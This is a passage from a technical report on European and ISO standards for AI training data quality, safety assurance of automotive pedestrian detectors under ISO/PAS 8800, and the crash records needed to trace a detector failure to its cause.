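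The draft of EN 18286 allows a company to add the standard's requirements to a quality system it already runs for its industry, rather than set up a second one. It gives medical devices as an example. A carmaker could do the same if it chose to follow the standard, for instance because it also sells detectors for products to which the high-risk duties apply.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

ISO and IEC finished their main data quality standards well before their European counterparts. The series has five main parts:

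- Part 1 explains the terms and concepts.
- Part 2 defines data quality measures.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, such as assigning responsibilities and making improvements.
- Part 4 describes the process, including how to organise the labelling of training data.
- Part 5 covers governance, meaning how the people accountable for an organisation direct and oversee this work.

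For the detector, Part 4 would help a team decide who draws the bounding boxes, who reviews them and what happens when the labeler and reviewer disagree. Part 5 concerns the board that must decide whether to delay a car's launch because the night images aren't good enough.

If European bodies adopted one of these parts, it would become a national standard in their member countries, but it would still need to be cited in the Official Journal to give a presumption of conformity.

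A European technical report, CEN/CLC/TR 18115, connects the ISO/IEC 5259 series with EU law. To find requirements that still need harmonising, it compares the quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 with those in older data standards and relates them to the AI Act. The report sets no requirements itself. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) reproduces its opening pages.

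The report's glossary shows why such work is necessary. It uses the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of an AI system, which covers any engineered system that generates outputs such as decisions for objectives set by people. The AI Act's definition is narrower, so the simple radar braking program mentioned earlier could be an AI system under the report's definition but not under the Act's.

### Data quality as formulas

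ISO/IEC 5259-2 takes characteristics such as accuracy, completeness and consistency from an older standard for data in general. It adds others that matter for machine learning, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Many of its measures divide the number of items that meet a condition by the number that should meet it. The table applies simplified versions of four such measures to the pedestrian detector, using invented figures.

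| Characteristic | Simplified measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | Correct boxes / boxes checked | 1,970 / 2,000 = 98.5% |
| Completeness of labels | People with a box / people visible in the checked frames | 1,176 / 1,200 = 98% |
| Completeness of records | Frames with a time, place and weather / all frames | 940,000 / 1,000,000 = 94% |
| Representativeness | Required conditions found in the data / all required conditions | 34 / 40 = 85% |

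Each ratio depends on choices that the formula doesn't show. In the last row, a condition such as "child, night, rain" counts as found even if it appears in only one frame. In the earlier example, 299 frames were needed to show a miss rate below 1%. If the company counted a condition only when it appeared in at least that many frames of its test set, the 85% might fall to 40%.

The measures can also conflict. A dataset with as many children as adults is well balanced, but it doesn't represent a street where most pedestrians are adults. A company therefore has to decide which characteristics matter for its purpose before it looks at the scores, because otherwise it could choose the ones on which it did well.

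The standard doesn't give a minimum value for any of these ratios. A carmaker therefore learns very little from a claim that a dataset "meets ISO/IEC 5259-2" unless the supplier also provides the measures, targets and results.

### Checking 2,000 boxes

Suppose the detector's training set has three million boxes. Reviewers choose 2,000 at random, compare each with its image and find 30 wrong, which is an error rate of 1.5%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so the reviewers also calculate a 95% interval. Wilson's formula works well for small percentages:

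(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.015), n is the number of boxes in the sample (2,000) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 1.1% to 2.1%, so the dataset probably contains between 32,000 and 64,000 wrong boxes. If a future rule limited errors to 2%, the company's estimate would meet the limit but the upper end of the interval would exceed it, so a usable standard has to specify which of the two must be under the limit.

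The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so a small supplier with 100,000 boxes has to check almost as many as a carmaker with three million to get the same precision. At half a minute per box, the check takes about 17 hours, which is manageable for both. The time rises quickly when a company needs a separate result for each of 40 conditions.

The check needs separate results for different conditions, because errors cluster. Suppose 0.5% of the bounding boxes show pedestrians on rainy nights, so a sample of 2,000 contains about ten of them. If three of those ten and 27 of the other 1,990 are wrong, the error rate is 30% for pedestrians on rainy nights and 1.4% elsewhere, but only 1.5% overall. Ten boxes are also too few to measure the rainy-night error rate well, since the confidence interval runs from 11% to 60%.

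The company can fix this by deliberately sampling images from rainy nights. If reviewers check 400 boxes from these images and find 120 wrong, the interval narrows to 26–35%. The company then knows it has to relabel its rainy-night images before training the detector on them.

Reviewers may prefer to check whole video clips, because they don't have to open a new scene for every box. But boxes in one clip often share the same mistake, so each adds less information than a box chosen separately. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

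design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of boxes per clip and ρ measures how similar the errors within a clip are. With 100 clips of 20 boxes each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 2,000 boxes provide about as much information as 690 independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.8–2.7%.

Reviewers who check only a random sample of existing boxes can't find a child whom annotators overlooked, because that child has no box. To find such omissions, they have to choose frames, look for every person in them and compare the result with the labels. Completeness therefore needs its own measure. For a detector that triggers braking, it may be the more important one, since an unlabelled child trains the model to treat children as background.

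The reviewers also need a rule for when a box is wrong. Suppose they require an overlap score (IoU) of at least 0.8 with a carefully drawn reference box. A distant child might be 20 pixels wide and 50 high. If the annotator's box is three pixels too far to the left, the score is 850 / 1,150, or 0.74, and the box fails. For a nearby adult 100 pixels wide and 250 high, the same three-pixel error gives 0.94, and the box passes. A stricter or looser rule would change the error rate even if the data stayed the same, and the effect would be largest for small figures far from the car. Two suppliers' error rates can't be compared unless both used the same rule.

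### The life cycle and the management system

ISO/IEC 8183 describes the stages in the life of data for an AI system, from the first idea through planning, acquisition and preparation to use and decommissioning. It contains no formulas, but it shows when each check for the detector should happen. Engineers can easily change the recording routes during planning, but if they discover after training that the data lacks a condition, they may have to drive for another winter to record it.

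The standard also distinguishes retiring the data from retiring the system. A licence for bought images may expire while thousands of cars still use a model trained on them. The company therefore has to decide in advance which records to keep, because it may no longer be able to look at the images when someone asks why the detector missed a pedestrian.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI across an organisation. Companies can get a certificate for it from an independent auditor. An annex lists controls, and four of them bear directly on the detector's data:

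- *Acquisition*: document how the organisation obtains and selects data, for example which images came from its own cars and which from a supplier.
- *Quality*: define requirements for data quality and make sure that the data meet them.
- *Provenance*: have a process for recording where data came from and how they have changed.
- *Preparation*: document the methods for cleaning and labelling data, and the criteria for choosing them.

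The organisation sets its own quality requirements. A company could therefore meet the control with the dataset in the example above if it allowed up to 5% label errors, or if it didn't require a separate figure for rainy nights. It can also leave out a control if it documents a justification.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a supplier complies with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard and so gives no presumption of conformity.

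The Commission also found it unsuitable in substance. Its reply to the Ombudsman cites "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the two management systems. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a carmaker, relabelling the rainy-night images might be a risk in the ISO sense because it could delay a launch, while leaving the labels as they are is a risk in the AI Act's sense because the car might hit someone.

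Certification also concerns the organisation and not a particular dataset. An auditor may sample a few projects and never open the detector's training images.

The certificate still has some value as evidence, though an authority doesn't have to accept it. A company that has it should already have named responsible people, recorded its data sources and investigated failures. Draft EN 18286 includes an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can see which procedures it can reuse.

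### Standards that arrived late

The European standards were originally due in April 2025. The 2025 request moved the deadline to August 2026, and slides published by the Council of the European Union projected delivery in the second half of 2026. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. One of these allows them to publish a draft directly after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, without the usual second vote. This saves months but removes a chance to catch mistakes that experts introduce while addressing comments.

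*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the July 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk requirements. Its Recital 2 cites late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

Such delays affect companies that build long-lived products more than most. A carmaker that starts recording images in 2026 for a car it will sell in 2029 has to choose its labelling rules now. If prEN 18284 later requires a measurement the company didn't plan for, it may have to revisit millions of existing bounding boxes.

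The AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found that finished standards didn't meet the Act's requirements.

### Who writes the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

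The complaint matters for data because a standard's technical details can shift costs between companies. If JTC 21 required providers to check labels separately for each condition, companies that sell annotated images would have more work. A reader of the draft can't find out whether an expert who argued against that requirement works for such a company.

The Commission replied that drafting is the job of private bodies, which it monitors but doesn't control. Seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission didn't know which companies the experts worked for, because the committee's internal platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC added that their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, and that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website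 and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The Commission cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. This is some evidence against the charge of domination, but it doesn't show who writes the text. A large company can pay someone to work on a standard full-time, while an academic may attend one meeting a month.

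The Commission's argument about conflicts of interest is weaker. It rejected the rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, which have much of the technical knowledge. But the complainant also asked for disclosure, which would exclude nobody. The Commission replied that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model.

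On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission made the arguments described above before that request.

Cost is another barrier, because the standards bodies sell their documents and a small supplier may need several of them before it can judge which ones apply. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once their references are in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, EN 18286 has been open to access requests since October 2026, but prEN 18284 and the ISO/IEC 5259 series are not open to them.

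Small firms and consumers have representatives in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives Small Business Standards about €1.65 million a year and ANEC €1.37 million for all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of specialist skills.

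### One set of standards for two laws

A company whose product falls under both the AI Act and an older product law could end up with two overlapping sets of documents. To address this, the July 2026 amendment adds a duty in Article 40(2) of the Act for the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both laws together. For example, a lift maker could run one set of tests on a camera that detects people in the doorway and use the results for both laws.

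Carmakers can't count on the same benefit, because Article 40 doesn't apply to vehicle systems. They get type-approval by meeting the approval acts themselves, not through a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A dataset standard would become compulsory for the pedestrian detector only if an approval act cited it, as UN Regulation No. 152 cites the ISO specification for the child dummy. That specification gives dimensions that a laboratory can measure. If the Commission cited prEN 18284 in the same way, it would also have to decide who sets the acceptable error rate for bounding boxes around children on rainy nights.

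## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require of vehicle datasets?

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive the requirements for a dataset from the vehicle's safety requirements and to document how they did so. It does not set a minimum number of images or an acceptable error rate for bounding boxes. Developers choose these figures and justify them in an assurance argument, the specification's counterpart of a safety case.

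ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary. ISO wrote it for road vehicles, whereas the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data for any kind of AI. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore links gaps in the image data to driving failures, such as a car not braking.

### The gap between two older standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The malfunction may result from a random hardware fault, such as a damaged memory cell, or a systematic one, such as a programming mistake. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how hard it would be to avoid harm. Together, these ratings determine an integrity level from A (lowest) to D (highest), or the rating "QM" (quality management) if ordinary quality processes are enough.

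A detector whose hardware and software work as intended can still miss a child in a dark coat if the model learned from too few similar images. Burton (2022) explains that methods for functionally safe software can be applied to the platforms on which a model trains and runs, but are poorly suited to errors caused by a lack of suitable training data or by unforeseen changes in the surroundings.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness. According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering firm, engineers ask under ISO 26262 whether they implemented the specified function correctly, under ISO 21448 whether that function is safe enough, and under ISO/PAS 8800 whether people can trust the AI system's decisions.

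ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the two older standards, can lead to different conclusions about the same part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. When the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, the perception system may mistakenly place it on the motorway and offer the function. Under ISO 26262, this event gets only a QM rating, partly because it's rare. With the same severity and controllability but the highest exposure, it would get level B. Under ISO 21448, engineers still have to assess the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it. The paper warns that some engineers wrongly treat a QM rating as proof that a part can't be dangerous.

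ISO 21448 already had an annex section on machine learning, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists among the relevant automotive documents. But a team that knew its detector performed poorly at dusk still needed a method for deciding which images to collect and showing that they were enough. ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 extends that annex with guidance on safety requirements, safety analyses and evidence for machine learning.

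### What the specification covers

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It excludes systems unique to special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities. It covers how a vehicle interacts with AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside camera that sends it warnings, but not how to build that camera.

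ISO/PAS 8800 has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as the models that companies use to propose labels. A general clause on confidence in development tools may still cover them.

The work covered by ISO/PAS 8800 starts after the vehicle-level hazard analysis, which engineers carry out under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. ISO concedes in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Most of the requirements therefore concern what a developer must analyse, record and justify. They apply only to companies that claim to conform.

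### How a gap in the data becomes a crash

The specification includes a causal model, which extends the one in ISO 21448. Suppose the training data contain no wheelchair users:

1. The root cause is a dataset requirement that lists adults and children but not wheelchair users, so nobody collects images of them.
2. The model doesn't learn to recognise them. This weakness is a *functional insufficiency*.
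3. A wheelchair user crosses in front of the car, which is the *triggering condition*.
4. The model returns no box. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects and "ghost" objects as examples of an *output insufficiency*.
5. The car doesn't brake, and unless the driver does, it hits the person.

The weakness can stay hidden for years because nothing goes wrong until the third step. Engineers can interrupt the sequence by correcting the requirement, testing detection of wheelchair users separately, or adding a radar that reacts to the person even when the camera model does not.

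A damaged memory cell could also make the box disappear, but the remedy would be different. If engineers replay the images on an undamaged computer and the box appears, the hardware is the likely cause. If the box is still missing, they have to check the software, the model and the data.

### The dataset lifecycle

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's mandatory data requirements. The developer must define a lifecycle for its datasets, analyse them for weaknesses that could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. The lifecycle must allow for repeated changes, because the safety requirements may change and cars in use may reveal new weaknesses.

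The table applies the steps to the pedestrian detector.

| Step | What goes in | Record that comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety requirements for the detector, operational design domain | Dataset requirements specification | Nobody thinks of wheelchair users |
| Design | Dataset requirements | Plan for sources, metadata, labels and separate datasets | Training and test drives use the same streets |
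| Collection and annotation | The plan, recordings, simulated images | Labelled dataset and processing log | Compression blurs small, distant figures |
| Verification | The dataset and its requirements | A pass or fail for each requirement | The data meet a badly chosen requirement |
| Validation | The dataset and the detector's intended use | Evidence that the data suit that use | Reviewers share the designers' assumptions |
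| Safety analysis, alongside the other steps | Requirements, design and data so far | Weaknesses, causes and countermeasures | The team finds only what it can imagine |
| Maintenance | Field data, changed requirements | New dataset version with reasons for the change | Retraining makes another case worse |

The specification names only four outputs: the lifecycle definition, the requirements specification, evidence from each phase and evidence from the safety analyses. A company can choose the form of its design plan or processing log.

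Each dataset requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement. For example, if the detector has to find children 40 metres away at dusk, the dataset needs images of children at that distance in that light. If the carmaker later wants emergency braking to work at higher speeds, the detector has to find children farther away. The team can trace that change to the dataset requirement and see which images to add.

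The specification also defines dataset safety properties from which developers derive further requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine in their paper on dataset safety: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Several overlap with the general data quality measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2. *Temporality* concerns whether the data are still current. Images from 2015, for instance, would contain hardly any electric scooters. *Integrity* means nothing has corrupted the data, and a team can check this after compressing or converting its images.

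Verification and validation can give different results. If a requirement calls for 5,000 frames of children at dusk, a dataset that contains them passes verification. But if the team filmed all of them in July, the dataset should fail validation for a car that people will also drive in winter.

For the safety analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four established methods:

- In a *hazard and operability study*, a team applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For dusk images, this leads it to consider what would happen if there were none, too few, or some with wrong labels.
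- In *fault tree analysis*, it starts with a known hazard, such as a car that doesn't brake for a child, and works back to possible causes in the data.
- In *failure mode and effects analysis*, it starts with one possible failure, such as an annotator skipping a frame, and works forward to the consequences.
- In *system-theoretic process analysis*, it looks for unsafe interactions. For example, one group may change the labelling rules without telling the group that labels the test set.

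The methods complement each other, because a fault tree requires an already identified hazard and failure mode analysis can overlook interactions. All of them depend to some degree on experts' imagination.

Maintenance continues after release, and a developer must reapprove a changed AI system before returning it to use. Retraining can unpredictably affect properties that engineers had already verified. For example, a team that retrains a system with 5,000 added images of wheelchair users must therefore also retest how well it detects children at dusk.

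### BSI's worked example: a stop-sign detector

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the January 2025 use case for BSI, the UK's standards body. The use case covers one round of development of a camera-based stop-sign detector in a self-driving vehicle. The method would be the same for pedestrians, although they vary in shape and can run into the road.

The example starts with a limit on the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins doesn't give the number. Engineers combine this limit with the number of signs they expect, the camera's frame rate and the worst-case braking distance. The result is three safety requirements for the detector:

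- It must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid a false detection with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames per second, the 1% limit on false detections still allows an average of one false stop sign every ten seconds, so the vehicle can't brake based on a single frame.

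Engineers then turn the safety requirements into ones that they can test on a model. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP). *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the model finds. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. The model must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

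A single score can hide a failure to meet one of the original requirements. Suppose a model finds 90% of stop signs without any false detections but never finds the rest:

average precision = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

This model meets the mAP requirement but misses 10% of signs, while the 95% requirement allows only 5%. Hawkins recognises the general problem and requires the developer to justify the claim that the mAP threshold satisfies all three safety requirements.

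### From the model to the data

The team in the example had about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. Hawkins sets five data requirements and describes how the team checked them:

| Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images of signs that the UK doesn't use |
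| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the annotators and checked random samples |
| Each sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| The data represent each viable combination of weather, light and other conditions | Added synthetic fog, rain and glare |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing German signs makes every remaining sign a valid UK one, but it doesn't add UK signs that Germany lacks. The equal-numbers requirement covers every sign in the UK regulations, so the German images alone can't meet it. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes, but the model can no longer distinguish those signs. This may not matter if the vehicle should respond to all of them the same way, but the team would have to argue that it should.

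The requirement for combinations is the hardest to meet. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

The 52,000 images cover 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 images per class. Even if every image of a stop sign showed a different combination, more than 500 combinations would have no image. Some of those won't be viable in practice, but the team also sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing. Synthetic images are the obvious way to cover the missing combinations.

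### The evidence and the argument

The team trains many candidate models, starting from one that had worked in an autonomous truck. It keeps those that meet the mAP requirements on the internal test data and chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The team records the reasons for each choice in a development log.

People who did not help develop the model then create a separate verification dataset. They add extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level measures how strongly software altered the images, so the team still has to relate it to how far a driver can see in real fog. If the model isn't good enough in thick fog, the developer may have to restrict where the vehicle operates.

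Hawkins builds the assurance argument in five parts: the safety requirements, the model requirements, the data, the trained model and the verification results. For the data, the team has to show that the images meet the five data requirements and that a dataset meeting them is good enough to satisfy the model requirements. The team can establish much of the first point by sampling and counting, but needs engineering judgement for the second.

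Translating the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the detector also takes judgement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that this has already been done for the AI component. According to the paper, it hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

The stop-sign example shows how much depends on this step. Suppose the vehicle passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss at most one. The camera captures ten frames of each sign, and the vehicle stops if the model detects the sign in at least five. If the model detects the sign in 95% of frames and its errors are independent, the vehicle misses about three signs in a million. But a branch in front of a sign may hide it in all ten frames. If every failure affects all the frames of a sign, the vehicle misses 5% of signs,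 or 25 per 1,000 miles. A model with the same 95% detection rate per frame can therefore easily meet the target or miss 25 times as many signs as allowed.

### Where Qualcomm's framework goes further

ISO/PAS 8800 names properties that a dataset should have, and Abbaspour and colleagues define numerical measures and pass-or-fail tests for some of them. One of their sample requirements is at least 10,000 fully annotated images. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if annotators have annotated only 9,500 of them, so the test helps a company catch images that its annotation process skipped.

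The dataset must also include pedestrians with no more than 70% occlusion, the share of a pedestrian that something else hides. In the sample tests, 69.9% passes and 70.1% fails. Annotators can hardly estimate occlusion that precisely, so two of them could easily disagree near the limit. More importantly, a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass. If the aim is to detect children stepping out from behind parked cars, the requirement should also set a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians.

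The paper also examines what the publishers of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset document about the nine properties. For all three datasets, it finds explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because the publications don't give measured label error rates or coverage targets. For nuScenes and Waymo, it finds no evidence that the training and test data are independent. A company that trains its detector on such a dataset therefore has to produce much of the evidence itself.

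The 2026 paper by Abbaspour and colleagues extends the framework from data to overall risk. Its example is the module that decides whether a car is inside its operational design domain. The paper derives nine requirements from the safety analysis, including:

- Accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads.
- If the module's confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
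- The module must classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

Developers then test whether these figures keep the overall risk below a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If not, they tighten the figures, perhaps by raising the confidence limit to 0.85. The specification leaves this process largely to the developer.

The paper presents the numbers as a proof of concept, and they need more work. The module calculates its confidence at least five times per second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in 180,000 calculations, but the other half of the same requirement allows only one in ten hours. Proving the risk target with 95% confidence also requires about three million kilometres without an event.

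### How complete is complete enough?

A team can check whether its dataset contains every situation on a list, but it can't list every situation that a car will meet. For example, someone may cross the road carrying a mattress over their head, or wearing a costume that hides their legs. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it offers no formula for dealing with unlisted situations. Developers have three main ways to support such an argument.

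Engineers usually start with scenario coverage, dividing the operational design domain into conditions and checking that the data include the important combinations. The stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations of only six conditions, and adding clothing, posture and road layout would quickly produce millions. Engineers can instead cover every pair of conditions, which takes far fewer images. But a dataset that covers fog with low light, fog with a hidden sign, and low light with a hidden sign may still lack all three together. Scenario coverage also does not reveal conditions that the engineers failed to list.

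Statistics can give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

If engineers sort 10,000 recorded pedestrians into kinds and 20 of those kinds appear only once, the chance that the next pedestrian is of a new kind is about 0.2%. At that rate, a million cars that each pass ten pedestrians a day would meet about 20,000 such people daily. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the kinds, and it assumes that customers drive in places similar to those in the recordings. It also doesn't measure how many of the unfamiliar pedestrians the detector would miss, since it may still recognise a person carrying a mattress by their legs.

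Field monitoring can find cases that nobody listed. The specification's clause on measures during operation covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk and retraining the model. A car can flag images that differ from the training data or detections with unusually low confidence. It could also save a recording when the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nothing.

Monitoring after release can overlook missed pedestrians, because a detector usually doesn't flag its own misses. If the driver steers calmly around the person, the car may not save a recording. Monitoring also works only after the car has met a situation, so the first wheelchair user it fails to recognise may be a real person in the road. Models that change while in use would be even harder to monitor. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that AMLAS, a method for building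 safety cases for machine learning, supports monitoring after release but doesn't fully deal with learning or adaptation in use.

Redundant sensors can prevent harm even when the camera model has a gap. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both sensors miss 0.1% of pedestrians. But a small child beside a parked car is hard for both sensors to detect. If the radar misses half of the pedestrians whom the camera misses, both sensors miss 0.5%, five times as many.

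The camera and radar models may also share a gap in their data. If engineers trained both on the same drives, with labels from the same annotators, both may fail to recognize wheelchair users. The software that combines the sensors' outputs needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever the radar alone detects an object, the car may stop for a metal drain cover. If it brakes only when the camera detects the object too, the radar can't compensate for what the camera misses.

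These approaches complement each other because they fail in different ways, but a developer must still decide when the evidence is enough. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, supports a new scale of safety integrity levels for AI. Under such a scale, a detector that triggers braking could, for example, need more evidence of completeness than one that only displays a warning. The survey also calls for a shift towards data-driven assurance, which it found the automotive sector had not yet adopted.

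### Automated driving and the next edition

ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. For a driverless shuttle, the developer would first use the vehicle-level analysis to determine the maximum rate at which the shuttle may fail to detect pedestrians. It would then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the detector and its data, and include the assurance argument in the safety case for the whole shuttle. ISO/TS 5083 doesn't cover emergency braking in an ordinary car, so the developer of a braking system would take the safety requirements from work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

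ISO is already preparing to replace the 2024 specification, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. On the same day, it proposed a two-part publicly available specification, but it later abandoned both parts in favour of a series of full International Standards (ISO, 2026). *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, proposed in March, would define the terms and concepts. *Part 2*, registered as a project on 7 October, would contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle.

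Part 2 would apply to any AI technology, with later parts adding detail for particular methods such as machine learning. The detailed rules on training data may therefore not appear until one of those later parts. Most of the other new standards on ISO's February list have a 36-month schedule. If Part 2 does too, ISO will publish it in about October 2029, so a team that starts recording pedestrians now will probably finish its dataset under the 2024 specification.

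## What must be recorded to trace a failure to its cause?

EU law requires carmakers to record some facts about a crash and to know which software was in the car. No vehicle rule requires anyone to keep records linking that software to the images, labels and annotation rules used to build its detector. The AI Act requires some of those records for high-risk AI, but not for vehicle systems.

### One missed pedestrian

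Suppose that at dusk in 2030, a car travelling at 45 km/h hits a man pushing a bicycle across a wet street. The emergency braking system did nothing, and the driver braked too late. With a complete trail of records, an investigator would follow nine of them to trace the failure to its cause.

| Record | What it shows in this case | Usual holder | Who demands it for emergency braking? |
|---|---|---|---|
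| Event record | Only the driver braked | The car | EU law and UN Regulation No. 160, for some crashes |
| Software version | Release 7.2 | Carmaker | UN Regulation No. 156 |
| Model version | Detector 31 | Carmaker or camera supplier | Nobody separately |
| Training run | Trained in 2028 on dataset 12 | Camera supplier | Nobody |
| Dataset version | Dataset 12 merges two older collections | Camera supplier | Only ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary |
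| Frame | 3,400 frames show someone pushing a bicycle | Supplier or data seller | Nobody |
| Annotation | Half the labels are "cyclist", half "pedestrian" | Supplier or annotation contractor | Nobody |
| Annotation guideline | The rule changed between versions 3 and 4 | Supplier or annotation contractor | Nobody |
| Safety requirement | "Detect pedestrians and cyclists" | Carmaker | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are voluntary |

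The cause is in the last row. Nobody decided whether to label a man pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian or a cyclist, so annotators used first one label and then the other. The detector scored the man 0.41 as a pedestrian and 0.38 as a cyclist. The software drops boxes that score below 0.5, so it did not report him.

An engineer who traced the failure only to the model version might add more images of people with bicycles and leave the contradictory labels in place. Following the whole trail is hard because the nine records are connected by eight links. If each link is intact in 95% of cases and breaks are independent, an investigator can follow the whole trail in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of cases.

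### What an ordinary car records

All new cars and vans in the EU have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. Under the General Safety Regulation, the recorder stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems just before, during and after a collision. UN Regulation No. 160 contains the technical details.

The recorder doesn't store camera images, so it can't show what the perception system received from the camera. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex requires it to store a data element only if the car has a sensor or system designed to provide that element. If that sensor has failed, the recorder stores the failure. In this case the camera was working, so there was no sensor failure to store.

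The recorder might not even save this crash. It must do so if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if an airbag fires, or if a pedestrian protection device such as a pop-up bonnet activates. A person is much lighter than a car, so the impact barely slows it:

speed change = v × m / (M + m)

Here v is the car's speed, M is its mass and m is the mass of whatever it hits and carries along. If a 1,500 kg car at 45 km/h hits a man and bicycle weighing 90 kg together, the car slows by about 2.5 km/h. Hard braking, at 8 m/s², removes another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is still below 8 km/h, so the regulation does not require a record unless an airbag or pop-up bonnet deploys.

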